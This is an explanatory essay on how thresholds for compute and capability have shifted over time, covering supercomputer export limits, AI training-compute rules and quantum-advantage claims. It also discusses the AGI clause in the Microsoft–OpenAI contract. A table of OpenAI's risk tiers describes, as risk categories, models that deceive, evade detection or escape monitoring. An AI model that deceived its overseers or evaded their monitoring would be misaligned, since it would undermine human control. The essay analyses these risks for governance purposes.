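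The limit applied to a computer's composite theoretical performance (CTP), measured in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). Exporters calculated CTP from the speed of each processing element, the length of the numbers it handled and, to a lesser extent, how quickly data moved inside the machine. They didn't have to run the computer, so there was no equivalent of weak elicitation. A computer above the limit needed an export licence, and the government could demand safeguards such as 24-hour surveillance.

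The table shows how the limit rose. Most of the figures come from *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006), a briefing for Congress. The first two figures defined a supercomputer, whatever its destination. The others are the limits for civilian buyers in countries such as China and Russia.

| Announced | Limit (MTOPS) |
|---|---|
| 1991 | 195 |
| 1994 | 1,500 |
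| January 1996 | 7,000 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 |

The limit rose almost a thousandfold in under 11 years, doubling about every 13 months on average. Officials had to keep raising it because ordinary computers kept getting faster. When Bill Clinton visited the computer maker Silicon Graphics in early 1993, an employee asked him to raise the limit because the company's workstations now exceeded it. By 2004, a new desktop computer ran at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS, 30 to 60 times the speed that had defined a supercomputer in 1991.

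Congress's audit agency, the General Accounting Office (GAO), examined one of these revisions in *Statutory Reporting Requirements for Computers Not Fully Addressed* (1999). The limit for buyers with military links was then 2,000 MTOPS, lower than the civilian limit, and single chips from Motorola and AMD already exceeded it. The government proposed raising the limits to 6,500 for military buyers and 12,300 for civilian ones. These were just above the speeds expected of computers due on the market the following summer, which would run at about 6,250 with four Pentium processors and 12,251 with eight.

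By then, the limit was a poor measure of danger. In a report on the change, the President conceded that military users had significant uses for computers of every speed, so no limit could separate harmless computers from those useful for weapons work. The government raised the limit because it thought it could no longer control computers below the new level.

The lower limit for military buyers also required judgement, which the rule was supposed to avoid. Exporters had to decide whether a buyer was civilian, which was hard in China, where many state-owned companies had ties to the army. GAO's *Information on the Decision to Revise High Performance Computer Controls* (1998) describes how 17 computers illegally reached a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory. An IBM subsidiary pleaded guilty to 17 violations and received the maximum fine, $8.5 million.

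### Where a limit can make sense

Goodman and colleagues wanted to replace bargaining between industry and government with a method that others could repeat. They started from three premises: that some important military problems require very fast computers, that some hostile countries can make use of such computers, and that the computers can be kept from those countries. If any premise is false, the controls have no purpose or can't work.

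Under the third premise, the lowest sensible limit is the speed of the fastest uncontrollable computer. A lower limit burdens honest sellers without stopping anyone else. Some computers are uncontrollable because manufacturers sell them in large numbers, through many dealers, in boxes small enough to move easily. Goodman and colleagues judged that a model became uncontrollable about two years after it went on sale.

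The first premise sets the highest sensible limit. Goodman and colleagues asked engineers and military users what the slowest computer was that could usefully do each sensitive job. A limit above that speed would leave some computers that can do the job uncontrolled. The required speed tends to fall over time, because better software needs fewer operations to get the same result.

In mid-1995, the fastest computers whose spread could not be controlled ran at 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS. One group of sensitive uses, in weapons research, began at about 7,000, and another, in military operations such as battlefield surveillance, began at about 10,000. A limit anywhere between 5,000 and 7,000 would therefore have covered both groups. Within that range, a government could choose a lower limit to be cautious or a higher one to allow more sales. It could also set the limit above 7,000, giving up control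 over a few sensitive uses to open a large market.

Goodman and colleagues expected the range of workable limits to disappear soon. They predicted computers whose export could not be controlled would reach 7,500 MTOPS by late 1996 or 1997, at which point controls could no longer restrict the first group of uses. They expected these computers to exceed 16,000 MTOPS before the end of the decade, which would put the second group beyond control too. Unless new and more demanding uses appeared, no enforceable limit would then protect anything on their list. They recommended reviewing the limit at least once a year.

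The gap also closes if buyers can combine ordinary parts into machines as powerful as the best supercomputers, because then there is nothing left to control, however demanding the sensitive uses are. Three years later, *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy* (Goodman, Wolcott and Homer, 1998) found that the controls were still viable but much weaker. It found many military uses, but few that clearly satisfied all three premises.

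The government adopted this method only in part. Its 1996 limit for civilian buyers, 7,000, matched the top of the range, but its limit for military buyers, 2,000, was well below the level considered enforceable in the study. GAO reported that officials could not explain how they had chosen the military limit.

GAO also found no empirical evidence in the study that computers of 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS were uncontrollable. The study's criteria were loose, and the number of units sold at which tracking became difficult could be anywhere from 200 to several thousand. American companies and their subsidiaries dominated the world market, so a determined government might have controlled more than the study assumed. These objections are serious because whether a computer is "uncontrollable" depends partly on how much effort a government is willing to make. The precise limit of 7,000 MTOPS therefore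 depended on a word as open to interpretation as "significantly" in an AI framework.

Events soon supported the study's conclusion, though not its evidence. GAO's *System for Controlling Exports of High Performance Computing Is Ineffective* (2000) reported that people had linked ordinary computers, which were not export-controlled, into clusters running at up to about 70,000 MTOPS, when the limit for a single machine was 28,000. One such cluster was in India, which faced the same limits as China and Russia. Officials at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory pointed out that clusters were harder to run than to build, so they were not perfect substitutes for single machines. But a limit on individual machines could no longer keep that much computing power from a capable buyer.

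### Why the United States changed the metric

Raising the limit could not fix a metric that ranked computers badly. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) explains why the government dropped CTP. The formula gave credit for operations on short numbers, which cheap chips were designed to do very quickly for video and sound. This overstated the chips' value for scientific work by as much as a factor of two. The formula also underrated vector supercomputers, specialised machines that apply one instruction to many numbers at once and that mattered most to weapons designers.

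The replacement, adjusted peak performance, counts only operations on numbers at least 64 bits long. It multiplies a vector processor's peak speed by 0.9 and any other processor's by 0.3, roughly matching their relative performance on real problems. The new limit was 0.75 weighted teraflops (a teraflop is a trillion operations a second). A vector machine reached this limit at a peak of about 0.83 teraflops, and a machine built from other processors reached it at 2.5.

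This was a better measure of what the government cared about, but it built a judgement about military value into the formula. The Bureau called the factor of 0.3 "a rough approximation". The limit still depended on what the government could control. The Bureau chose 0.75 partly because Chinese clusters of ordinary computers were already on the list of the world's fastest machines.

The change had taken a long time. GAO reported in 2000 that government experts and industry agreed CTP was outdated and invalid. President Clinton said in January 2001 that he supported ending the controls because there was no meaningful standard, but a 1997 law required them to continue. That law referred to CTP by name and required the President to justify each change to Congress. The Bureau also admitted in 2006 that officials had repeatedly forgotten to update a figure of 500 MTOPS in one provision while they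 raised the main limit several times.

An appendix to the National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* (1991) had already called fixed supercomputer thresholds obsolete and suggested indexing them instead. An index would have saved years of argument over each revision. But it would only have moved the limit sooner, which would not have helped once computers too widely available to control were powerful enough for dangerous uses.

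### The limits on AI training

For AI, lawmakers count the total arithmetic operations used to train a model instead of measuring a machine's speed. This is a physical quantity that outsiders can in principle verify, like the enrichment level of uranium. The best-known limits are 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ operations.

| Rule | Limit | What crossing it triggers | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | The law presumes "systemic risk"; the provider must notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and secure it | In force; the Commission gained enforcement powers on 2 August 2026 |
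| US Executive Order 14110 (October 2023) | 10²⁶, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Reports to the federal government on training, security and safety tests | President Trump rescinded it in January 2025 |
| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶, including later fine-tuning | A public report before release and reports of critical safety incidents; developers with over $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a safety framework | In force since 1 January 2026 |

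None of these limits forbids anything by itself. The formal test for the EU's stricter class is whether a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities", and the law presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations has them. The provider can argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also place a model below the limit in the stricter class, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists.

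The duties on providers began in August 2025, but for the first year the Commission couldn't fine anyone for breaking them. The Commission can now evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026).

### Estimating a model's training compute

A common rule of thumb is that training takes about 6 × N × D operations, where N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) it trains on. Processing each token takes two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust each parameter takes about four more.

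Meta's Llama 3.1, released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters in its largest version, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵

The model therefore used almost four times the EU limit but well under California's. Meta would have had to train a model of the same size on about 41 trillion tokens to reach 10²⁶ operations.

The rule is harder to apply to models that use only some of their parameters for each token. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 14.8 trillion tokens. V3 has 671 billion parameters, but only 37 billion are active for each token. Counting only the active parameters gives an estimate of 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the EU limit, while counting all of them gives 6 × 10²⁵, six times the limit. The first estimate is the right one because inactive parameters add no operations, but an outsider who knew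 only the model's total size would wrongly conclude that it exceeded the limit.

The rule also leaves out reinforcement learning, in which a model may generate many attempts at each task before learning from them. SB 53 counts this later training too. As developers use more computation for it, outsiders will find it harder to estimate the total from the size of the model and its training data.

### How many models exceed the limits

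There is no exact public count because many developers no longer publish the necessary figures. By June 2025, Epoch AI had identified more than 30 models above 10²⁵. In April 2026, Bertuzzi reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models were expected to pass the EU limit within months. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected 10 models above the higher limit of 10²⁶ by 2026 and more than 200 by 2030.

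When developers don't disclose how much compute they used, outsiders have to estimate it, with much less certainty. Epoch AI looked for models whose benchmark scores matched those of models known to exceed 10²⁵ FLOP, then estimated their training compute, sometimes without enough information to do so directly. Outsiders therefore have to guess from a model's capability whether it used enough compute, which reverses lawmakers' use of compute as a proxy for capability. This is a bigger problem for the public than for the Commission, because a regulator can demand the real figures from the developer.

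### Better algorithms, distillation and computation at time of use

The first objection also undermined the supercomputer limits. As algorithms improve, developers need fewer operations to reach the same ability. If efficiency triples every year, an ability that took 10²⁵ operations in December 2023, when EU negotiators agreed on the Act, would take about 3.7 × 10²³ three years later. A limit on effective compute would correct for this, but regulators could no longer check it against computing records.

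Meanwhile, computing power gets cheaper and developers spend more on it, so each year the fixed limit covers more models that are unremarkable by current standards. It also misses small models that have become as capable as the large ones of 2023.

People who notice only one of these effects want to raise or lower the limit, depending on which one they notice. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports that France and Germany pressed the Commission to raise it to spare their own companies. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio also supported revising the limit and adding a way to rebut the presumption of risk. The Commission can change the limit without a new law, but as of April 2026 it had not committed to doing so.

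The case for raising the limit is weaker than it was for supercomputers. The United States stopped controlling computers that buyers could get anyway. A model trained with 10²⁵ operations may be ordinary in 2026, but its developer can still test it and add safeguards, and it is at least as capable as a model trained with that many operations in 2023. Raising the limit makes sense if experience has shown that such models are safe, or if regulators are too busy to review them all. The existence of larger models justifies raising it only insofar as they make the smaller ones irrelevant to an attacker.

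Distillation is a more direct way around a limit. A developer trains a small "student" model on the answers of a large "teacher", and the student picks up much of the teacher's ability with far less computation. By the rule of thumb, training a student with 8 billion parameters on 5 trillion tokens takes 2.4 × 10²³ operations, about one-fortieth of the EU limit. This count leaves out the operations used to train the teacher, although the student couldn't have learned the same things without them.

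After training, developers can also get more out of a model by letting it work for longer. A model uses about 100 times as much computation to write 100,000 tokens of reasoning before it answers as it does to write 1,000, but the compute used to train it stays the same. A limit on training compute would treat Astra the same whether OpenAI gave it five minutes to attack a browser or the 29 hours it actually took.

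In *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), Sara Hooker concluded from problems like these that the existing limits were short-sighted and unlikely to reduce risk, because the relationship between compute and danger is too uncertain and changes too fast.

### Compute as a first filter

Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler replied to this sort of criticism in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024). They agree that compute is a poor measure of danger and shouldn't determine a model's safeguards, but argue that it should be used to pick out the few models that deserve a closer look.

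Training compute works well as an initial filter for deciding which models to assess, because a developer knows roughly how much it will use before training starts. Developers can run capability tests only once a model exists, and the results depend on how testers elicit its capabilities. A compute threshold is also easy to apply, and it exempts almost every company and university that trains models without requiring them to run tests. If a harmless model exceeds the threshold, the developer has to do an unnecessary assessment, which is much less disruptive than an unnecessary halt.

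This answers most complaints that the limit is too low. It doesn't help with dangerous models below the limit, because nobody gives them the closer look. The EU partly addresses this by letting the Commission reclassify smaller models, but someone has to notice them first. SB 53 includes no such power, but it requires a state agency to review the definitions every year from 2027 and recommend changes to the legislature.

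How much these misses matter depends on which danger the law is meant to address. New abilities have mostly appeared first in the largest models, so a compute threshold can give regulators early warning of them even if smaller models catch up a year or two later. A threshold is much less useful for stopping a known ability from spreading, because regulators would have to lower it every year, and it would eventually cover more developers than they could supervise.

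### Capability tiers behind the filter

Once a model is past the EU's filter, someone still has to judge what it can do. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, asks developers to define measurable "systemic risk tiers" in terms of capabilities, including at least one tier that the model has not reached. Signing the Code is voluntary. The Commission presents it as a practical way to comply with the Act, but European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), last updated in October 2026, notes that following it does not create a legal presumption of compliance. Only formal technical standards can do that, and the Commission has not yet requested any for general-purpose models.

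OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the company's May 2026 document for complying with the Code and SB 53, applies to models that EU and Californian law cover, so its scope depends on compute. The Preparedness Framework does not depend on legal compute thresholds. The table summarises the tiers for three of its four risks.

| | Cyberattack | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Loss of control |
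|---|---|---|---|
| Tier 1 | Help like that in public sources, or material help with known methods | Little more than a search engine offers, or minor help for experts | Completes complex tasks below expert level; deceives only in narrow, heavily prompted cases |
| Tier 2 | Automates attacks on reasonably hardened targets, or the discovery and use of relevant flaws | Meaningfully helps novices create known biological or chemical threats | Roughly matches an expert on long tasks; can reliably evade many kinds of detection |
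| Tier 3 | Develops severe zero-day exploits for many hardened critical systems, or plans and executes novel attacks, on its own | Helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or engineers one without people | Outperforms the best experts; monitoring can't reliably rule out that it is escaping control |

OpenAI has no settled tiers for the fourth risk, harmful manipulation, and expects to rely mainly on monitoring after release. It also calls the loss-of-control tiers exploratory, except those about self-improvement.

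When a model reaches a tier, OpenAI decides case by case whether the remaining risk is acceptable, considering the tier, the safeguards in place and a safety margin. It records its reasoning, including foreseeable conditions under which that reasoning would no longer hold. If the risk is too high, OpenAI doesn't release the model without further safeguards. At least every six months, it decides whether the reports on its most capable models need updating, though it can skip an update if a more capable model is due within a month.

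The tiers raise the disputes that the compute limit avoided. OpenAI describes the cyber tiers as "measurable thresholds", but they contain no numbers, and Tier 2 depends on phrases such as "substantial capability uplift". In cybersecurity and biology, Tiers 2 and 3 largely repeat the High and Critical levels of the Preparedness Framework, so the arguments about the words "many" and "hardened" also apply to a document that OpenAI uses to comply with the law.

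The Frontier Governance Framework covers single incidents with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, a much lower threshold for harm than the Preparedness Framework's. OpenAI applies nearly the same capability levels to both, although a model could presumably help someone kill 60 people without meeting a definition meant for attacks that kill thousands. OpenAI can account for this difference when it judges the remaining risk, but a reader can't tell from the tiers whether it has.

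A more immediate problem is that Astra now has no cyber tier left to reach, although the Code requires at least one. Tier 3 for cyberattack, the highest cyber tier in the May framework, uses the same wording as Critical, which OpenAI says Astra has reached. OpenAI could add a fourth tier, but it would have to describe an ability more dangerous than Critical. Unlike the voluntary frameworks, this one has an outside authority overseeing it. The Commission can now evaluate the model itself and fine OpenAI if it finds that the company has broken the Act.

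## Quantum supremacy: a milestone whose comparison point kept moving

Officials had to keep raising the supercomputer limits because ordinary computers kept getting faster. Physicists had the same problem with a milestone in quantum computing. In *Quantum computing and the entanglement frontier*, John Preskill (2012) used the name "quantum supremacy" for the point at which quantum systems can perform tasks "going beyond what can be achieved with ordinary digital computers", whether or not those tasks are useful.

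This definition compares a quantum device with the best that ordinary ("classical") computers can do, and both keep improving. Preskill acknowledged that nobody could prove that classical computers are unable to keep up, because there might be clever ways to simulate quantum systems that "have somehow eluded us so far". In practice, a claim of supremacy means that a device has beaten the best known classical method. A better algorithm could still refute the claim, even after many failed attempts to find one.

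### The Sycamore experiment

Google announced in October 2019 that its Sycamore processor had reached quantum supremacy. Sycamore used 53 qubits, the quantum counterparts of bits. A full classical description of 53 qubits takes 2⁵³ numbers, or about 9 quadrillion, and each extra qubit doubles the total.

The task was random circuit sampling. Sycamore applied a partly random sequence of 1,113 operations on single qubits and 430 on pairs, then measured every qubit to get a string of 53 zeros and ones. It repeated this many times. A perfect device would produce some strings more often than others, and the goal is to match those frequencies. Researchers chose this task because it suits quantum devices and is very hard for classical computers.

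Sycamore's error rate was around 0.6% for each operation on a pair of qubits and 4% for each measurement, so the chance of getting through all 430 pair operations and 53 measurements without an error was below 1%. Errors in the single-qubit operations lowered it further. The resulting fidelity, a measure of how close the device came to the ideal, was about 0.2%. Roughly speaking, one output string in 500 came from the right distribution and the rest were noise.

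To estimate fidelity, researchers calculate how likely a perfect device would be to produce each string they observed. They average these probabilities, multiply by the number of possible strings and subtract 1. A perfect device scores about 1, and a machine that picks strings at random scores about 0. With 25 million strings, chance typically moves the score by only about 0.0002, so even a score of 0.002 is detectable.

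But this calculation requires the probabilities that classical computers supposedly can't work out, so Google tested easier circuits and extrapolated to the hard ones. In Quantum Frontiers' *Has quantum advantage been achieved?* (2026), the physicist Dominik Hangleiter calls the evidence in such experiments "a proxy of a proxy", though he finds it convincing.

Google's Sycamore processor took 200 seconds to complete a task that Google estimated would take a leading supercomputer 10,000 years. Martinis and Boixo (2019), in *Quantum Supremacy Using a Programmable Superconducting Processor*, presented the experiment as a milestone that Google had set itself to check that its designs were going in the right direction. Brooks Foxen, a graduate student on the project, told Fernandez (2019), in *Achieving Quantum Supremacy*, that better hardware and algorithms would probably reduce the 10,000-year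 estimate, but that the lead was large enough to justify the claim of quantum supremacy.

### From 10,000 years to less than 200 seconds

IBM, which was building its own quantum computers, disputed the estimate the same month. Google had assumed that the full list of 2⁵³ numbers was too large for a supercomputer's working memory, so it had based its estimate on a slower method that needs less memory. At eight bytes per number, the list takes up about 72 petabytes. IBM pointed out that the Summit supercomputer could keep it on hard disks. In *Leveraging Secondary Storage to Simulate Deep 54-qubit Sycamore Circuits*, Pednault, Gunnels and colleagues (2019) estimated that Summit would then need about two and a half days, although they didn't run the calculation.

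IBM's *On “quantum supremacy”* concluded that "this threshold has not been met", since Preskill's term was for things that classical computers can't do. But IBM's estimate of two and a half days for a classical computer is more than 1,000 times as long as Google's 200 seconds. IBM was right if "can't" means "can't at all", but Google's claim holds even on IBM's figures if it means "can't in a comparable time". Google and IBM therefore disagreed about what the milestone meant as well as how fast a classical computer could do the task.

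IBM's simulation would also have given the exact probability of every string, whereas Sycamore produced a sample that was mostly noise. A classical computer can match Sycamore's score by drawing about one string in 500 from the correct distribution and picking the rest at random.

Pan, Chen and Zhang (2021), in *Solving the sampling problem of the Sycamore quantum circuits*, took advantage of the low score by using 512 graphics processors (GPUs) to generate a million strings in about 15 hours, with a fidelity of about 0.37%, higher than Sycamore's. Other groups reduced the time to minutes. *Classical sampling of verifiable graph-state quantum advantage experiments* (Qiu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) reports that one group eventually produced better samples than Sycamore's in less time than the experiment had taken.

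Most of this improvement came from algorithms. *Questions and Concerns About Google's Quantum Supremacy Claim* (2023) credits several groups with methods about ten billion times faster than those Google had used. A speed-up of that size would cut 10,000 years to about half a minute.

### Larger circuits and a different word

Experimenters could widen the gap again by making the task harder. In 2021, a team at the University of Science and Technology of China (USTC) ran a 56-qubit circuit on its *Zuchongzhi* processor. According to *Strong quantum computational advantage using a superconducting quantum processor* (2021), simulating the circuit took 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as simulating Sycamore's. By Google's 2019 estimate, this task would have taken a supercomputer one to ten million years. The USTC team estimated at least eight years, compared with 1.2 hours on *Zuchongzhi*.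 Although the task was much harder, the classical baseline had improved so much in two years that the claimed lead fell from 1.5 billion-fold to about 58,000-fold.

Google later ran an experiment with 70 qubits, and USTC ran one with 83. Quantinuum used 56 qubits with much lower error rates. In January 2026, Hangleiter knew of classical simulations that matched the earlier Sycamore experiment, but none that matched these later ones. Yet fewer than half of the people in each of two audiences he polled, mostly physicists, thought anyone had achieved quantum advantage. He found that many had dismissed the idea after the Sycamore simulation and hadn't kept up with later work, so the failure of Google's 10,000-year figure had damaged the credibility of experiments that didn't depend on it.

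By then, most researchers were using the word "advantage". Critics had objected that "supremacy" recalled white supremacy and encouraged hype. In Quanta Magazine's *Why I Called It ‘Quantum Supremacy’* (2019), Preskill explained that he had considered "advantage" but thought it too weak, because a horse that wins by a nose also has an advantage. "Advantage" is less likely to mislead the public, but it is even vaguer about how large the lead must be. The Quantum Insider's *Quantum Advantage Has Likely Been Achieved* (2026) warns that a field loses credibility if it quietly rewrites its milestones after reaching them.

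### The search for results that can be checked

If no classical computer can simulate a circuit, none can directly check its output either. Recent experiments have tried different ways to get around this.

In 2025, Google's Quantum Echoes experiment measured a physical quantity instead of collecting random strings. Researchers ran a circuit forwards, disturbed a qubit, ran the circuit backwards and measured the effects of the disturbance. Another quantum computer could check the resulting number by repeating the measurement. The review *Quantum Advantage* (2026) reports that the measurement took 2.1 hours for circuits with 65 qubits, about 13,000 times faster than the estimated 3.2 years on the Frontier supercomputer.

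This claim has held up so far. In April 2026, Google's *Tensor Networks with Belief Propagation Cannot Feasibly Simulate Google's Quantum Echoes Experiment* (2026) ruled out another promising classical method. In November, *A provably efficient classical algorithm for simulating OTOC⁽¹⁾ in 1D* (2026) gave a fast method for a simpler version of the quantity, with the qubits in a line, whereas Google measured a more complex version on a two-dimensional grid. Two of the new algorithm's developers had been student researchers at Google, so the company was helping look for weaknesses in its own kind of experiment.

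IBM built the checks into the circuit. On 30 July 2026, IBM (2026) and the University of Chicago announced a demonstration. They said that the computation was beyond leading classical methods and that there was good reason to trust the result. The circuit consists mostly of Clifford gates, a restricted set of operations that classical computers can simulate easily. Extra qubits detect errors, and the researchers discard every run with a detected error. They then add T gates, which make the circuit hard to simulate, but only where the gates don't disturb the checks. This lets them calculate a minimum fidelity for the hard circuit from the easy one.

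The fidelity was at least 0.284, far higher than Sycamore's. But within weeks, Manabe, Gu and Pan had calculated the probability of every string IBM published (*Classical Simulation and Design Frontiers for IBM's Doped Clifford Sampling Experiment*, 2026). Feng Pan had also worked on the 2021 simulation of Sycamore. The table shows what happened to this circuit and three related ones.

| IBM's circuit | Quantum result | Classical result |
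|---|---|---|
| 70 qubits in a line, no T gates | Fidelity about 0.37; 1,950 seconds | Samples from the ideal distribution in 1,265 seconds on 8 GPUs |
| 70 qubits in a line, 468 T gates (the July announcement) | Fidelity at least 0.284; about 16 minutes | Probabilities of all 2,051 published strings in 37 minutes on 256 GPUs |
| 64 qubits in a ring, 314 T gates | Fidelity at least 0.349; 870 seconds | Fidelity at least 0.908; 864 seconds on 8 GPUs |
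| 64 qubits, with more T gates early in the circuit | Fidelity at least 0.162 | Beyond the methods that Qiu and colleagues used |

The second row is for calculating the probabilities of known strings, which isn't quite the same as simulating the task, which is to produce new ones. Manabe and colleagues estimated that matching IBM's sample would take about 10.6 minutes on the same machines. At a fidelity of 0.284, only 583 of the 2,051 strings would need a full calculation.

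Their method worked because the qubits formed a line with two open ends, so they could process the circuit from one end to the other instead of following all 70 qubits through time. This reduced the largest table of numbers they needed to 2³⁵ entries, compared with 2⁴³ in IBM's own search for a classical method. IBM then joined the ends into a ring. Manabe and colleagues judged that their methods could not simulate the ring, but three months later Qiu and colleagues had simulated it with a different method.

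Qiu and colleagues also explain why the ring was vulnerable to classical simulation. In this design, the checks that made the result trustworthy also helped make the circuit easy to simulate, because they left few places for T gates except near the end, where the gates add little to the classical computation required. Only one of the 314 T gates was in the first 50 of the circuit's 73 layers.

IBM's team badly overestimated how long the circuit without T gates would take on a classical computer. It put the time at up to 10²⁵ seconds, more than 20 million times the age of the universe. That estimate assumed methods that work poorly when qubits are strongly entangled, meaning that their measurement results are linked. But the entanglement in this circuit was so strong that half of the output bits were equivalent to coin flips, and the other half could be worked out from a table that fits in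 the memory of two GPUs.

Within a week of the successful attack on the ring, IBM's team posted the last circuit in the table. It has 35 T gates in its first half instead of one, uses fewer checks, and has less than half the certified fidelity. This fits the idea of a trade-off between checks and difficulty, though Qiu and colleagues show that the trade-off is not a general law. The circuit was still unbeaten when they published in November.

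IBM announced two other claims on the same day in July, one with Algorithmiq and one with Qedma, RIKEN and BlueQubit. Classical methods were still catching up with earlier machines. In August, *No quantum advantage (yet) in the world of tensor networks* (Hernández, 2026) reported that, for some models of disordered magnets, a classical calculation was more accurate than a quantum annealer, a specialised type of quantum computer.

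### Keeping score in public

Many of these exchanges took place on the Quantum Advantage Tracker, a website that IBM set up with the Flatiron Institute, BlueQubit and Algorithmiq. Teams post their circuits and results, anyone can submit a classical challenge, and independent reviewers assess the submissions. A problem can be listed as a baseline, active or superseded. IBM's *Quantum advantage tracker* says the aim is to allow rapid correction without "requiring a new paper for each round".

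A status that can change to "superseded" suits such a milestone better than a single announcement, because it makes clear that the claim was always provisional. The 2019 claim that a classical computer would need 10,000 years to match Sycamore turned out to be false, even though Sycamore's performance had not declined. AI uplift trials have a similar problem, since the tools available to the comparison group also change.

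Putting a date on the claim helps only partly. Hangleiter's definition of quantum advantage requires that no classical machine can solve the task "at the time", which protects a claim against faster computers built later. It doesn't protect against IBM's 2019 objection that an existing supercomputer could solve the task. It is also unclear whether an algorithm discovered in 2021 that would have run on 2019 computers counts against a claim made in 2019.

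The dispute was productive because the experimenters published enough for others to attack, and their rivals had good reason to try. IBM had a competing quantum computer when it challenged Google, and seven years later it was defending its own claims. IBM also learned from the attacks what to fix, first the open ends of the line and then the late T gates. These circuits were safe to publish, but some evidence about an AI model's ability to help with weapons is not.

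Also, nobody needed to settle the dispute quickly. IBM's figure of two and a half days remained an untested estimate, and Pan, Chen and Zhang didn't match Sycamore's score with independent samples until two years later. Suppose a law had required banks to replace their encryption once a quantum computer achieved supremacy. Sycamore couldn't have broken that encryption in 2019 or 2021, but the banks would have had to decide in October 2019 whether to believe Google or IBM, and by the end of 2021 they could have argued that the duty no longer applied.

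## Artificial general intelligence as a contract term

Microsoft and OpenAI signed a contract with the same weakness as the imaginary encryption law. In July 2019, when Microsoft first invested in OpenAI, OpenAI announced that it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to pay for computing power, with Microsoft as its preferred partner. Microsoft's rights would not extend to artificial general intelligence (AGI), loosely an AI that can match people at almost any mental task.

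The clause was an if-then commitment, like the later safety frameworks. The Information reports that Microsoft executives had few reservations about it in 2019, because people in the industry regarded AGI as a fantasy. A few years later, Microsoft was selling products such as Copilot that depended on OpenAI's models, and the clause had become a serious commercial risk.

### The definition and who applied it

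Since 2018, OpenAI's charter has defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Its 2019 contract with Microsoft used nearly the same words, as The Verge reported in *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed* after the agreement became an exhibit in Musk v. Altman. However, the contract refers to "a system" rather than "systems", so a collection of specialised programs might meet the charter's definition but not the contract's.

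OpenAI's nonprofit board, which then had six members, would decide when the company had attained AGI. VentureBeat quotes OpenAI as saying that such a system would be "excluded from IP [intellectual property] licenses and other commercial terms with Microsoft."

Outsiders could dispute the board's decisions about AGI or argue that it should already have declared AGI. Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, alleged in a 2024 lawsuit that GPT-4 had already reached AGI, according to Freethink's *Elon Musk sues OpenAI and claims it has achieved AGI*. Few experts would have agreed, but the definition contained few criteria that a court could use to test the claim.

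### Why the definition resists a test

Economists routinely measure the value of work, but applying the phrase "most economically valuable work" also requires deciding which work counts. Suppose people earn 40% of all wages for work done on a computer, and an AI outperforms them at every part of it. The AI is well short of "most" if physical work counts, but it exceeds the threshold if only computer work does.

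The value of a task also falls once AI can do it cheaply. Suppose all work is worth $100, and an AI outperforms people at tasks worth $60 of that. If competition then cuts the price of those tasks by 90%, they are worth $6, or about 13% of the new total of $46. The AI is as capable as before, but it no longer outperforms people at most work, measured by value.

"Outperform humans" leaves open whether the comparison is with an average worker or the best in the field, and whether those people may use AI themselves. OpenAI's *Our vision for the future of AGI* gives a different definition, systems that are "generally smarter than humans", with no mention of autonomy or economic value. A system could be smarter than most people in conversation and still be a poor employee because it forgets what it learned last week.

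### The Turing test

Alan Turing faced a similar problem in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). He thought the question "Can machines think?" was too meaningless to discuss and proposed replacing it with a game. An interrogator exchanges written messages with a person and a machine, and tries to tell which is which. Turing predicted that in about fifty years, an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying them correctly after five minutes of questioning.

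People later turned Turing's forecast into a pass mark of 30% of judges fooled. In 2014, the University of Reading announced that a chatbot, Eugene Goostman, had passed the Turing test by convincing 33% of its judges. The chatbot posed as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, which gave the judges a reason to excuse its odd English and gaps in knowledge.

Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen ran a much better test in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025). Participants chatted for five minutes with a person and an AI system at the same time, then had to say which was the person. They took OpenAI's GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time when it was told to play an introverted young person who used slang, and Meta's Llama 3.1 56% of the time with the same instructions. They took ELIZA, a simple program from the 1960s, for the human 23% of the time, and GPT-4o, without the persona, 21% of the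 time.

Participants in this test had to choose which of the two was human, so a perfect imitation would score 50%. GPT-4.5 scored 73%, meaning that participants chose it more often than the actual human. Without the persona it scored only 36%, so whether the model passed depended on a paragraph of instructions. This is another example of the elicitation problem, and it also shows how much the test rewards acting.

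Very little changed after GPT-4.5 passed the Turing test. Two weeks after Jones and Bergen posted their results, OpenAI announced that it would withdraw the model from its service for developers because a cheaper one did about as well. The experiment is good evidence that AI can impersonate strangers online, which matters for fraud. But it didn't settle whether machines think, and if a contract had used the Turing test to define AGI, Microsoft would have had a strong reason to dispute the definition.

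### Replacing the line with degrees

One response is to stop asking whether a system is AGI and ask how far along it is. In *Levels of AGI* (2023), researchers at Google DeepMind proposed five levels of performance, rated separately for narrow and general systems:

| Level | Performance |
|---|---|
| Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person |
| Competent | At least as good as the median skilled adult |
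| Expert | At least as good as the 90th percentile of skilled adults |
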